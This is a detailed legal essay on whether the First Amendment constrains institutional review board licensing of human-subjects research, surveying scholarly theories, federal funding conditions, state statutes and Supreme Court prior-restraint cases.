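This is a form of intermediate scrutiny, a milder test for laws that regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally. The test is also milder than its wording suggests, because the Court has since explained that a restriction is "no greater than is essential" as long as the government would achieve its aim less effectively without it. A rule can therefore pass even if a less restrictive rule would have worked nearly as well.

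A law loses the benefit of this test when the government's reason for acting is the message itself. It then faces strict scrutiny, under which it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. In *Spence v. Washington* (1974), a college student was convicted after hanging a US flag from his window with a peace symbol taped on it. The state's interest in punishing him concerned what the altered flag expressed, and the Court overturned the conviction.

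A court can also review a law about conduct more strictly when a particular person would break it by speaking. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court considered a statute against giving "material support" to terrorist groups. The statute covers training and advice as well as money and weapons, and the challengers wanted to teach such groups to settle disputes peacefully. The government asked for the O'Brien test, but the Court applied a more demanding one because the challengers would have broken the law by communicating a message. It still upheld the statute, given the government's interest in fighting terrorism.

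### Weinstein's defense of the boards

James Weinstein's *Institutional Review Boards and the Constitution* (2007) appeared in the same Northwestern symposium as Hamburger's *Getting Permission*. Weinstein tested the IRB laws against existing Supreme Court doctrine and found them largely constitutional.

As Chen reports it, Weinstein argues that the prior review requirement does not target the expressive parts of research. A board has the same reasons to worry about a study of prisoners whether the investigator hopes to show that prisons work or that they don't. The rule is therefore content-neutral and burdens speech only incidentally, so the milder test applies. Few judges would deny that protecting people from injury is a substantial interest. Weinstein also argues that the rule applies to private researchers through the terms of federal grants, not by force of law, which would be an answer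 to Hamburger even if the boards did regulate speech.

Hamburger's response in the same volume, *Two-Dimensional Doctrine and Three-Dimensional Law* (2007), describes Weinstein as examining how the IRB laws would fare under Supreme Court doctrine, whereas Hamburger's own view is that the laws *should* be considered unconstitutional. Because he wants the Court to reconsider its existing tests, he could be wrong on every point about them and still maintain his position.

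That makes his position hard to refute but less useful to a researcher with a lawsuit. Hamburger's better reply to Weinstein is in his exchange with Epstein from the same year, where he described, with some sarcasm, what a defender of the boards has to believe. Perhaps, he suggested, a state may license speech so long as it defines the licensed activity broadly enough to include conduct too. Perhaps the effects on speech are merely incidental once the government has defined disturbing speech as a threat to health and safety. A judge could find both suggestions troubling without any interest in seventeenth-century history. *Humanitarian Law Project*, decided three years later, lends some support to the objection about breadth, because the Court did not apply the milder test when the government used a statute mostly about money and weapons to restrict teaching.

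Chen disagrees with Weinstein, arguing within existing doctrine. The Common Rule lists what boards must examine but lets them consider other matters too, apart from a few they should leave alone, and several of its criteria are abstract. A board could therefore reject a study because it disliked the applicant's viewpoint, and it would be hard to show that the board had broken the rule. On this reading, the rule targets the expressive parts of research as much as the rest.

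Chen's point is about what boards could do and doesn't prove that many do it, but it identifies where Weinstein's argument is weakest. It is easy to say that any effect on speech is incidental when a board reviews a dose, but harder when the board reviews only a list of questions, because it is hard to identify any conduct that the speech is incidental to.

### Robertson's ends and means

John Robertson defended review boards, but he also argued in *The Scientist's Right to Research* (1977) that scientists have a constitutional right to do research. Most later writers build on his argument or attack it.

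The First Amendment protects publishing, so Robertson reasoned that it must also protect writing and printing, because nobody can publish without them. By the same logic, he argued, it must protect earlier stages, which for a scientist include the experiment. He compared scientists to reporters, and the Supreme Court had remarked in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that press freedom "could be eviscerated" if reporters had no protection at all when they went looking for news.

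The right Robertson derived from this strongly protects a scientist's freedom to choose what to investigate, because the state may not rank ideas by their worth. It gives weaker protection to the choice of method. In a passage Ram quotes, Robertson says that the scientist "may not cause direct, substantial harm to the cognizable interests of others". He also thought that laws requiring informed consent protect people's autonomy and welfare whatever the research is about.

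The same person could therefore defend both the right to do research and the boards that review it. This complicates Hamburger's argument, because a court could accept that the First Amendment protects research and still uphold most of what the boards do.

But Robertson's distinction does not settle the question of licensing. A law can regulate means by punishing anyone who experiments on people without their consent, or by forbidding researchers to begin until a committee has approved the consent form. Hamburger does not object to a suitable law of the first kind, but thinks the second kind intolerable when the research consists of speech. A defender of the committee has to show why punishment afterwards would not be enough, and a right to choose ends doesn't help with that.

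### McDonald's narrower claim

Barry McDonald, a law professor who wrote about the subject in 2005, thought the First Amendment protects scientific expression, including against laws that restrict it incidentally, but does not contain a right to research as such. He thought this protection often gives courts enough reason to examine a law about research.

McDonald's theory protects more research than it first appears to because he defines expression broadly. In a passage that Ram quotes, McDonald includes a scientist's "receipt of information from a willing provider", the publication of results, and even the recording of observations. An interview is largely the receipt of such information, and a board that tells a sociologist to destroy her recordings is interfering with a record of what she observed. The theory might therefore give considerable protection to the people who complain most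 about IRBs, though it would give little to a chemist.

McDonald also suggested a way to tell whether a law against an experiment is really a law against information. The test is whether the government would still have the same reason to object if the discoverer were the only person who ever performed the procedure and nobody else learned how. If so, the law is about conduct, but if the government's worry would disappear, its concern was the spread of knowledge.

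### Ram's theory of knowledge production

Ram wanted the First Amendment to protect experiments, but she thought the usual arguments for this were bad ones.

One argument treats an experiment as expressive conduct, like the student's flag in *Spence*. Under that case, the person must intend to convey a particular message, and viewers must be very likely to understand it. Ram argues that experiments generally meet neither requirement. A scientist who adds a reagent to a dish is trying to find something out, not to convey a message, and often no one else is watching. Ram also relies on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which law schools had treated military recruiters differently from other recruiters to show their disagreement with the military. The Court found that this treatment conveyed a message only because the schools explained it. If an explanation were enough, the Court reasoned, people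 could turn any conduct into speech by talking about it.

Ram accepts that conversations among researchers, or between researchers and the people they study, may well be protected expression. She does not want to rest the whole case on this, because it would be arbitrary to protect a team that talks but not a scientist working alone. Still, the concession applies to much of the research that human-subjects review covers.

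Ram's objections to Robertson's theory, that research is a necessary precursor to speech, are more damaging. The theory depends on a right to gather news that the Supreme Court has praised but hardly ever enforced. In *Branzburg*, the reporters lost and had to reveal their sources to grand juries. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), a man who wanted to learn about conditions in Cuba could not get a passport valid for travel there. The theory also has no obvious limit, since stealing documents and tapping telephones can lead to excellent journalism. Ram adds that someone who bakes a cake in order to write about it online could claim the same protection as a physicist. Robertson tried to limit the theory to science and the press because of the value of what they produce, but this requires judges to decide which kinds of speech are worth more, which he had said the state may not do.

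Chen defends the precursor theory against these objections, arguing that a guarantee of free publication would mean almost nothing if the state could interfere at will with the work that leads to it. He also thinks that the expressive and non-expressive parts of a project are too mixed to separate, so courts should treat the whole process as protected. This approach avoids having to sort the parts, but it does not solve the cake problem.

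Ram argues instead from her view of the purpose of free speech. On most theories of the First Amendment, she says, it exists partly to stop the government from controlling which ideas and information people have available. People produce knowledge through philosophy, art and experiment, and courts already protect philosophers and artists. She argues that a government that may not censor a finding should not be able to suppress it by preventing its discovery. For example, a state that could forbid research on gun violence would never have to censor evidence about whether laws allowing people to carry guns openly save lives or lead to more deaths.

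Ram therefore keeps the O'Brien test but changes one condition, so that the government's interest must be unrelated to suppressing the *production of knowledge*. A law is presumptively invalid if its purpose is to keep people from discovering something, but presumptively valid if its purpose is to prevent harm done in the course of discovering it. Laws aimed at the content of scientific publications would face strict scrutiny, as they do under existing doctrine.

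Ram's discussion of cloning shows how much depends on the legislators' purpose. Suppose a state bans the cloning of human embryos for research. If legislators voted for the ban because the research would make it easier to clone babies, Ram thinks it fails, since the state could simply ban the cloning of babies. She thinks the ban would probably survive if they voted for it to protect the women who would have to supply the eggs. There is some basis for that concern. Woo Suk Hwang, the South Korean scientist who falsely claimed to have made the first stem cell lines from cloned human embryos, obtained more than 2,000 eggs from 129 women, including at least one junior member of his team. Ram admits that requiring free and informed consent would interfere with much less research than a ban, but the milder test doesn't require the state to choose the least restrictive rule.

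A law with the same wording could thus be constitutional in one state and unconstitutional in another, depending on why legislators voted for it. Legislators would presumably learn to give reasons that courts accept. Ram concedes that purpose is difficult to identify, but answers that the Supreme Court requires judges to identify it in other areas of constitutional law. The Court does require this, but the requirement does not make the motives of a hundred legislators easier to discover.

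Ram's theory gives Hamburger little help against review boards. She classes informed consent as a rule about how researchers work, so she thinks it would probably escape serious scrutiny, and she cites Hamburger as taking the opposite view. The Common Rule also bars boards from weighing long-range effects, which helps their case because she thinks fear of those effects is the kind of motive that invalidates a law. The criterion "the importance of the knowledge" would be harder to justify under her theory, because a board that turned down a nearly harmless study whose question it thought trivial would be deciding what is worth knowing.

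Ram and Hamburger disagree about the phrase "generalizable knowledge". Both treat the pursuit of such knowledge as close to what the First Amendment protects. Hamburger concludes that a rule is suspect if it applies only to people pursuing it. Ram would look at why the government adopted the rule, and the hospital scandals are a fairly convincing explanation.

### Post's objection to the question

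In *Constitutional restraints on the regulations of scientific speech and scientific research* (2009), Robert Post argues that neither "speech" nor "research" is a good category for constitutional analysis, though people commonly contrast the limits on regulating the two. In his view, a court should instead consider a specific act and its relationship to constitutional values.

Ordinary law already works somewhat like this. A doctor who tells a patient to stop taking insulin has only spoken, yet a court can hold the doctor liable for the resulting harm. If the same doctor writes an article attacking insulin treatment in general, the First Amendment protects the article, even though the words may be nearly identical. The difference is that the patient depends on the doctor's advice, while readers of the article are taking part in a public argument.

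The approach avoids the strange results of treating an interview and an injection alike because both are research. But a scientist planning a study would find it hard to apply, because judges have never agreed on a list of constitutional values, let alone on how to rank them.

### Five activities

Suppose a legislature made it illegal to do any of the following without a committee's approval, and said the purpose was to prevent harm. Ram discusses virus research, consent rules and publication directly. Most of the other verdicts come from applying a writer's general reasoning to the case, and those for Post are the least certain.

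| Activity | Weinstein | Robertson | McDonald | Ram | Post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking voters their opinions | Probably lawful, unless he would make an exception | Unlawful | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| A survey on trauma | Lawful | Lawful to secure consent, not to control the topic | Doubtful | Lawful to secure consent, not to control the topic | Depends on who is asking whom |
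| Injecting an experimental drug | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Altering a virus | Lawful | Lawful to prevent direct harm to others | Lawful to prevent an escape, doubtful to prevent misuse | Lawful to prevent an escape, presumptively unlawful to prevent misuse | Depends on the experiment |
| Publishing a mathematical model | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful in most cases |

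Injecting a drug is easy to classify as conduct because it can hurt someone regardless of what the investigator believes or whether anyone writes up the result. Even Hamburger accepts that acts may be licensed because they are dangerous.

The theories agree nearly as well about publication. If an epidemiologist needs permission to print equations that describe how a disease spreads, that requirement is a prior restraint on speech. Courts presume such restraints are invalid, but have occasionally allowed them. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although the government dropped the case after the information came out elsewhere. A model distributed as working software is a harder case, because computer code can both communicate ideas and operate a machine.

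Polling voters on their opinions is a problem only for Weinstein's position. A poll contains almost nothing for the government to regulate except speech, and after *Humanitarian Law Project* it would be difficult to argue for the milder test. Weinstein may well have anticipated this, since Hamburger says only that he reached "largely" the opposite conclusion. The problem has little practical effect, because the Common Rule would exempt most opinion polls.

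In the boards' daily work, the theories disagree most sharply about the trauma survey. A question about a sexual assault can cause distress because the person understands what the words mean, and a law that responds to the meaning of words is normally a law about speech. But a respondent differs from a member of the public who comes across an upsetting book, because someone has picked her out and approached her, perhaps through the clinic that treats her.

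Robertson and Ram would both let the state require the woman's consent before she is questioned, but not ban the topic. Boards most often ask for changes to a questionnaire, which falls between those two measures. Ram's distinction between how researchers work and what they discover does not help much here, because the wording of a question is part of both. McDonald would at least make the government justify the change. For Post, it would presumably matter whether the questioner was the woman's own therapist or a sociologist. That seems the most sensible distinction, though the Common Rule does not draw it.

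The disagreement over the virus is about which danger the law is meant to prevent. An altered flu virus that escapes from a laboratory can kill people even if nobody reads the paper, so on McDonald's test a law against escapes regulates conduct. Ram agrees, and would uphold a rule confining such work to laboratories with suitable containment. But the danger that somebody else will copy the experiment depends on what others learn. Ram thinks a ban adopted for that reason would fail in court, and would often be futile as well because the work can be done in another country. Of the two teams that made bird flu spread easily among ferrets, one was in the United States and the other in the Netherlands. She leaves room for exceptions where the knowledge could only do harm, or where the government could lawfully have blocked publication.

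Ram's general answer to the fear of misuse is that the state should punish the person who misuses the knowledge. She draws on *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), in which the Court refused to hold a broadcaster liable for airing a telephone call that someone else had recorded illegally. Her answer is persuasive for editing human embryos, where the person to deter would usually be a doctor who could lose a clinic and a license. It is much less persuasive for a virus, since the punishment would come after the outbreak. A legislature that restricts this kind of research is also likely to fear both accidents and misuse, and under Ram's test the outcome would depend on which fear a judge considered the real reason for the law.

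## How the requirement binds: grants, state law and liability

These theories concern what a law may do, but most American researchers who go before a review board are following a university policy rather than a law addressed to them. Their universities adopted these policies to qualify for federal money. The government has much more freedom in choosing what to pay for than in telling people what to do, so if a board's approval is only a condition of funding, a judge can uphold the requirement without deciding whether an interview is speech.

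### From the grant to the researcher

Institutions now make their written promise to HHS on a form called the Federalwide Assurance, which they file with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). There were 12,533 active assurances in February 2025, according to the supporting statement for OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form*.

The university then makes rules for the people who work and study there. In October 2004 Columbia's provost told everyone on the main campus by email that they had to pass a training course before doing research on human subjects, and that going ahead without training and review "could have serious consequences". The rule covered graduate students, who had promised the government nothing and might never receive a federal grant.

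Universities have a strong reason to enforce such rules. One assurance covers the whole institution, so OHRP can suspend that assurance if a single researcher fails to comply. In the late 1990s OHRP's predecessor briefly shut down research at about half a dozen institutions. Greg Koski, a former head of OHRP, wrote that the suspensions had created "a climate of fear".

Until recently, the assurance also applied to research that the government did not fund. Besides the statement of ethical principles that Hamburger attacked, the form had a box that American institutions could check to extend the Common Rule itself to all their non-exempt studies. Kelly (2024), in *The Implications of “checking the box” on Your Federalwide Assurance*, explains that checking the box gave OHRP authority to investigate studies HHS had not funded, which often surprised the institutions that had checked it.

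Institutions were not always free to limit their promise of review to federally funded research. In the 1970s the department could hold a failure to review research without federal funding against an institution that applied for grants. For a while in the 1990s, Hamburger reports, officials apparently refused assurances from institutions that would not make the wider promise. At that time, only about half a dozen of the nearly 500 institutions with the main type of assurance had declined to make it. Declining became easier after 2000, and by 2006 the number of institutions that had done so had reached 164, according to AAUP's *Research on Human Subjects* (2006). The University of Chicago was one of them, but its social science board still reviewed work without federal funding. Nearly 80 percent of the projects the board saw were privately funded, paid for by the researcher or not funded at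 all.

In March 2026 OHRP removed the statement of principles and the box from the form, carrying out a plan the department had announced in the Federal Register in June 2025. A university's promise to the federal government now covers only research that a federal agency conducts or supports. Universities may still apply the Common Rule to their other research as their own policy, but OHRP no longer oversees that research.

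### No right to a grant

John Robertson defended the boards by arguing that First Amendment rights are negative. They stop the government from interfering with research but do not require it to fund research, so they offer limited protection against the terms of a grant. The AAUP's 2001 report compared board review to peer review. Funding agencies already judge the scientific merit of proposals without objection, and the report concluded that they may also ask whether the risks are reasonable. It found no violation of academic freedom when a university applied the same rules to unfunded scholars, since they too have a duty not to harm their subjects.

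This is a good defense of reviewing government-funded studies. Hamburger objects that officials used the funding to set up a permission system for people who had not asked for funding. He adds that a scholar's duty to avoid harm does not settle how the government may ask a university to enforce that duty.

He also denies that the university's consent solves the problem. A federal employee can agree to keep quiet about secrets learned at work, which waives one exercise of a right. But the First Amendment provides that Congress shall make *no law* abridging the freedom of speech, and in his view Congress cannot gain the power to make one by getting someone's consent. His argument is stronger here because the university signs the agreement, not the researcher who has to wait for review.

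### What the Supreme Court allows

An unconstitutional condition is a term attached to a government benefit that makes the recipient give up a constitutional right. Hamburger relies on the doctrine against such conditions but calls it "ill-defined and amorphous". The three most relevant cases do not all favor the same side.

The federal government funded family planning projects on the condition that they not counsel or encourage abortion. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld this condition because it restricted only the funded project, not the organization running it. A clinic could still discuss abortion in a separate program paid for with other money. By that reasoning, the government can require a board's approval for the studies it funds, as long as it leaves sociologists free to do other studies without that approval.

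But in the same opinion the Court called universities "a traditional sphere of free expression" and wrote that rules against vague and overbroad laws limit the government's power to control speech there through grants. This helps both Hamburger and Chen, who complains that the criteria for approval are too abstract to restrain a board. The passage was not needed to decide a case about clinics, however, so a lower court could give it little weight.

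*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) is the best of the three cases for the government. Universities would lose federal funds if their law schools denied military recruiters equal access. The Court reasoned that Congress could have required equal access directly without violating the First Amendment, so it could also make access a condition of funding. This reasoning nearly settles the question for drug trials, because few people think the First Amendment prevents Congress from regulating injections. It leaves open whether requiring permission for an interview burdens speech, and *FAIR* does not help the government if Congress could not impose that requirement directly.

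The decision closest to Hamburger's theory is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), which came nine years after *The New Censorship*. Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, on condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some of the groups worked with prostitutes and did not want to take a public position. The Court struck down the condition as applied to American groups, holding that the government may define the program it is funding but may not use the money to control speech outside that program. The condition reached outside speech because an organization could hardly profess a belief in its funded work and disclaim it elsewhere.

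The old statement of ethical principles somewhat resembled that pledge, because a university had to adopt it for all its research on people in order to get money for some. But a university could negotiate its own code, and a promise about how to treat research subjects is less plainly an opinion than a declaration against prostitution. A researcher with no federal money could still have made a respectable argument from the 2013 decision. The 2026 form removes most of the basis for that argument, because its condition applies only to funded studies, and both *Rust* and the 2013 decision allow conditions of that kind.

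The lower-court case that most helps Hamburger is *Stanford v. Sullivan* (1991). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had made researchers agree to get government approval before discussing preliminary results in public. A federal district court held the condition unconstitutional, warning that the opposite ruling would invite "censorship wherever government funds flow". It did so even though the government was paying for the study, so funding does not justify every condition. But the NIH had demanded control over what the scientists announced, and a review board's power to protect subjects is harder to describe that way, at least in medicine.

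### The fear of negligence suits

Hamburger thinks boards would keep much of their reach even if the government attached no terms to unfunded work. Suppose a university sends its federally funded studies to a board but lets a psychologist with private money go ahead without review, and a volunteer in the private study has a breakdown. The volunteer's lawyer will ask why the university took a precaution for some subjects and not for others. Courts often treat the usual practice in a field as evidence of reasonable care, and board review is the usual practice, so the university's lawyers will advise it to send every study to a board.

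The AAUP's 2001 report described the same reasoning. Federal advisers had foreseen it in 1978, when the national commission on human subjects observed that widespread use of boards "may create a standard of care for the conduct of all research". By 2007 Hamburger was arguing that the government no longer needed to press universities about unfunded studies because negligence law now put the same pressure on them.

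There is fair evidence that universities fear such suits, and much less that the fear is justified. The AAUP's reports of 2001, 2006 and 2012 all mention this fear as a reason for reviewing unfunded work. But Hamburger's discussion of tort law in *The New Censorship* cites no judgment against a university for skipping review, and the AAUP wrote in 2006 that it had the impression, though no hard evidence, that experience did not support the fear.

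Other motives could produce the same policy. The AAUP pointed out that the government had given universities little idea of what alternatives would be acceptable. An administrator who proposed one would also have to explain why subjects of unfunded research deserved less protection, or argue that nobody needed a board. Many of the 164 institutions that had declined the wider federal promise seemed to keep reviewing everything. That suggests federal pressure was no longer keeping the policy in place, but habit could explain this as well as fear of being sued could.

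The argument also has a legal difficulty. Hamburger himself recommends negligence suits in place of licensing. If the prospect of those suits leads a private university to require permission, it is hard to blame the First Amendment violation on tort law alone. Hamburger sees this, and concedes that the government may publish safety standards and urge institutions to follow them. He objects that the government promoted a method it could not lawfully impose, spread it through unconstitutional conditions, and then let state courts penalize anyone who did not use it. The negligence argument thus depends heavily on the argument about grants, because if the conditions were lawful, the custom they created is much like any other safety custom.

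### How the AAUP changed its mind

The 2001 report treated the boards as a reasonable condition of federal funding. Five years later, a subcommittee chaired by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson was far more critical. It objected to the boards' power to weigh a study's risks against its importance, writing that "there could hardly be a more obvious potential threat to academic freedom". It recommended that surveys, interviews and observation of adults in public places be exempt, without a board having to confirm the exemption, and it urged universities to create separate procedures for research without federal funding. It took no position on Hamburger's constitutional claim.

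In AAUP's *Regulation of Research on Human Subjects* (2012), Thomson's new subcommittee, which now included Zachary Schrag, went further and objected that review of interviews interferes with freedom of speech. Nobody needs approval from a "Moral Review Board", it wrote, to ask a neighbor about voting or the teaching of evolution, and a researcher should not need it either. This is close to Hamburger's view of interviews, but the subcommittee offered it as a reason to amend the rules and did not ask a court to strike them down. It also thought that riskier research might well need board review, and it ruled out a return to no regulation.

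Universities had done little with the earlier advice. Very few had written separate procedures, and those that had made only small changes. One university, for example, reviewed its ongoing unfunded studies every three years instead of every year. HHS was meanwhile asking whether to require institutions with some federal funding to apply the Common Rule to all their human-subjects research. The AAUP opposed this, partly because universities would lose the chance to experiment with separate procedures. The government eventually dropped even a narrower proposal to cover clinical trials without federal funding, as CITI Program's *Overview of the Final Rule Revisions* records.

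### Laws that command review directly

Some legislatures have passed laws instead of relying on grants. The table gives these laws as Chen described them in 2015, and the penalties may have changed since.

| Jurisdiction | Research covered | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Medical or psychological research involving a physical or psychological intervention, unless it is for the subject's own care | Civil penalty, generally up to $2,000 |
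| Virginia | "Human research", as the statute defines it | Class 1 misdemeanor |
| Maryland | All research using a human subject | None given by Chen |
| Denmark | Health research projects | Fine or up to four months in prison |
| Norway | Medical and health research | Fine, up to one year in prison, or both; up to three years in aggravated cases |
| Taiwan | Research using human specimens or a person's biological, psychological, genetic or medical information | Administrative fine of NT$100,000 to NT$1 million |

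In the three American states, the duty applies even without a grant, so the government cannot cite one to answer a constitutional challenge. Chen finds that these states' statutes restrain boards no better than the Common Rule does, which would make them easier for a researcher to challenge under the First Amendment. The foreign laws carry heavier penalties than the Common Rule but mostly do not cover social scientists. Taiwan's health department excluded social, behavioral and humanities research from its statute, although the science ministry still asks for proof of submission to ethics review when it funds such work. Denmark and Norway also let a researcher appeal to a national committee, which the Common Rule does not provide for.

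The change to the federal form may have made state laws more important. Virginia's statute exempts research that federal rules govern, so removing the box could move a privately funded study there out of federal oversight and under a state law with criminal penalties. A commenter warned OHRP that the removal would affect which studies fall under state law. OHRP agreed that this could happen in some states and said it had delayed the change to give institutions time to coordinate with their legislatures.

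### Researchers in court

Chen discusses two lawsuits involving review boards, both in federal district courts, and neither ruling settles Hamburger's question.

In *Halikas v. University of Minnesota* (1996), an investigator sued the university and its board in a dispute over a study of the drug gamma hydroxybutyrate. The court ruled for the university without a trial, holding that there is "no substantive due process right to conduct human-subject research". Substantive due process protects certain fundamental liberties even when the procedure for taking them away is fair. Chen thinks the court went too far and worries that later judges will leave researchers with only procedural complaints. But a judge could accept this holding about due process and still find that the First Amendment protects an interview.

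The University of Minnesota is public, so the Constitution plainly applies to it. A researcher at a private university must also show that the review board acts for the government. In *Missert v. Trustees of Boston University* (1999), the court remarked that a board's decision "may well constitute state action", though this was not part of its ruling. Chen supports this remark by noting that federal rules set the board's membership and procedures and forbid the university to approve research the board has rejected.

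The Supreme Court has usually required more than public funding and regulation before treating a private institution as a state actor. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), it held that a private school was not acting for the state when it fired teachers, even though public money paid for nearly all its budget and the state regulated it closely. A private university could similarly argue that federal rules require its board to review a funded study but do not dictate the board's decision. This argument is stronger against a researcher who objects to a particular refusal than against one who, like Hamburger, objects to having to ask permission. For unfunded work, the university can now add that no federal rule required the review.

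## The legal tests a permission requirement must pass

A researcher could still lose after convincing a judge that a review board acts for the government and that the study it delayed was protected speech. The Supreme Court presumes that permission requirements for speech are unconstitutional, but it has upheld some of them. Its decisions set out what a licensing body must do to keep its power.

### Film censors

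In the early 1960s it was a crime in Maryland to show a film that the State Board of Censors had not approved. A Baltimore theater owner named Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to the board. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but its courts convicted him anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

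Freedman objected to what happened after the board refused a film. The exhibitor had to sue, could not show the film in the meantime, and had no assurance of a quick ruling. In the only reported case that showed how long this took, the first ruling took four months and final victory on appeal took six. Freedman did not argue that a state may never ask to see a film before it is shown. The Court had narrowly rejected that argument in 1961.

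The Court held that a state may require exhibitors to submit films only under three conditions:

1. The censor must bear the burden of proving that the First Amendment does not protect the film, for example because it is obscene.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The Court did not trust the board to restrain itself, reasoning that a censor may care less than a judge about free expression because "the censor's business is to censor". Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case.

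Justices William Douglas and Hugo Black agreed with the result but wanted to abolish film censorship, however fast the censor worked. Their position is close to Hamburger's view of licensing. The majority allowed film censorship to continue, and Maryland revised its statute and went on censoring films until 1981, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*.

History gives weaker support for an absolute rule against prior restraints when the licensed activity is conversation. Bhagwat (2015), in *Posner, Blackstone, and Prior Restraints on Speech*, points out that English licensing applied to the printing press, and that nobody in the founding era imagined a system of prior restraints on spoken words. English licensing is therefore a closer precedent for a board that approves articles than for one that approves interviews, although it is hard to imagine the founders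 welcoming the second.

### Newspaper boxes and park permits

Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, let its mayor decide each year which newspapers could put vending boxes on public property. The mayor had to give reasons for a refusal, but the law did not limit those reasons. The mayor could attach any conditions he considered "necessary and reasonable". The publisher of the *Plain Dealer* challenged the law without applying for a permit. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Court held by four votes to three that the mayor had too much discretion.

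The majority thought such a law does harm even if the mayor never abuses it. A newspaper that needs a permit next year may hold back criticism of the mayor this year, and no court can detect what it chose not to print. If the mayor refuses a permit out of spite, the newspaper will struggle to prove it, because a judge has no standard for checking the decision. A duty to give reasons doesn't solve this, since the mayor could write that the permit was not in the public interest. Limits on the mayor's discretion have to appear in the law itself, in a binding interpretation of it, or in a well-established practice.

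The dissenters argued that if a city could ban newspaper boxes entirely, it could also license them. The majority disagreed, relying on two earlier cases about loudspeaker trucks. A city could ban the trucks for everyone, but it could not let the police chief choose who could use them.

The rule against open-ended discretion applies only where a permit is closely connected with expression. A building inspector could use his discretion to obstruct an unpopular newspaper that wanted a new plant, but the Court considered building permit laws too blunt a tool for censorship to be struck down before anyone had misused them.

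The Court heard a case about Chicago's park permits, which fall between building permits and film licenses. The city required a permit for any park event with more than 50 people. The Park District had granted some applications for rallies to legalize marijuana and refused others. The organizers argued that the district, like a film censor, had to go to court each time it refused a permit.

In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a content-neutral permit rule like Chicago's does not have to meet the conditions in *Freedman*, though it still needs adequate standards and effective review by a court. Chicago's rule covered picnics and soccer games as well as rallies, and none of its 13 grounds for refusal concerned what a speaker might say. The park district had to decide within 28 days and give written reasons for a refusal, and applicants could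 appeal to the district's superintendent and then to a state court.

### Stopping dangerous information

A separate line of cases concerns publications that nobody needed permission to print but that the government wants a court to stop.

In 1927 a Minneapolis weekly called *The Saturday Press* accused the chief of police of illicit relations with gangsters, and the county attorney of doing nothing about it. The county attorney sued under a state law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers and won a permanent injunction. The Supreme Court reversed it by five votes to four in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). The Court objected that the publisher had to convince a judge that the charges were true and that he had printed them for good reasons (Open Casebook's *Prior Restraints* reprints an edited version of the opinion). Officials who thought the paper had lied about them could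 sue for libel.

The Court listed the sailing dates of troopships, obscenity, and incitement to violence as possible exceptions. It did not explain what else might qualify, and later cases did little to clear this up, according to *Freedom of Expression in the United States* by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China.

The Pentagon Papers case tested the exception for military secrets. Daniel Ellsberg, a former military analyst, had photocopied a top-secret 7,000-page history of American decisions on Vietnam, and *The New York Times* began publishing articles based on it on June 13, 1971. The attorney general warned of "irreparable injury to the defense interests of the United States". Later that month, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *New York Times v. United States* that the government had not justified a restraint.

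All nine justices wrote separately, so the case produced no single test. Lower courts often look to Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which Justice Byron White joined. Stewart would have allowed an injunction only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. White added that the government might still be able to prosecute the newspapers afterwards.

Eight years later a judge found that the government had met this test. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret". Morland said he had worked from public sources. The government replied that some of the material was not public, and that information from open sources could become dangerous when combined. Hans Bethe, a physicist whose article on the hydrogen bomb was among the published sources, swore that parts of Morland's text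 described the weapon's essential design and did not appear in the public literature.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), District Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against the technical passages. He said the Pentagon Papers decision did not control the case because those papers were historical, the government had shown little danger from them beyond embarrassment, and no statute had specifically covered them. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, prohibited disclosing data on weapon design with reason to believe that it would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

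Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches to building a hydrogen bomb that don't work, though he accepted that nobody could build one from the article alone, since that would take large industries and many skilled scientists. He reasoned that wrongly allowing the article might result in "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", while wrongly stopping it would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake.

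The comparison has obvious force, but it would justify almost any loss of free speech if the possible disaster were large enough, even if the chance of it were remote. It is also hard to see how the harm was "direct" or "immediate" if a foreign government would first have to spend years building the weapon.

No higher court ruled on this reasoning. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979. Warren's decision is therefore one trial judge's preliminary ruling, based on written statements, and does not bind other courts.

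The Federation of American Scientists urged the two sides to settle the case out of court and warned Warren that research on recombinant DNA might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish. Even if courts followed Warren's decision in such a case, they would be approving an injunction against particular passages, not a rule requiring every biologist to submit papers for clearance.

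### How review boards compare

Chen compares research to a parade because both involve conduct that affects other people. The Court has upheld parade permit requirements that let officials consider only time, place and manner, but it struck down a Louisiana law that in effect let officials choose which views people could express in the street. The table applies the tests for film censors and park permits to IRB review under the Common Rule.

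| Safeguard | Licensing based on content | Content-neutral permit | IRB review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Short, fixed period to license or sue | No fixed number, but Chicago allowed 28 days | None for a first decision: fails |
| Published reasons | Not enough without clear standards | Chicago gave written reasons to the applicant | Written reasons for a rejection, to the investigator only: partly meets |
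| Appeal | Prompt decision by a court | Effective review by a court | No appeal in the rule, and uncertain access to courts: fails |
| Breadth of criteria | Explicit and neutral | Reasonably specific | Listed, but abstract and open-ended: doubtful |
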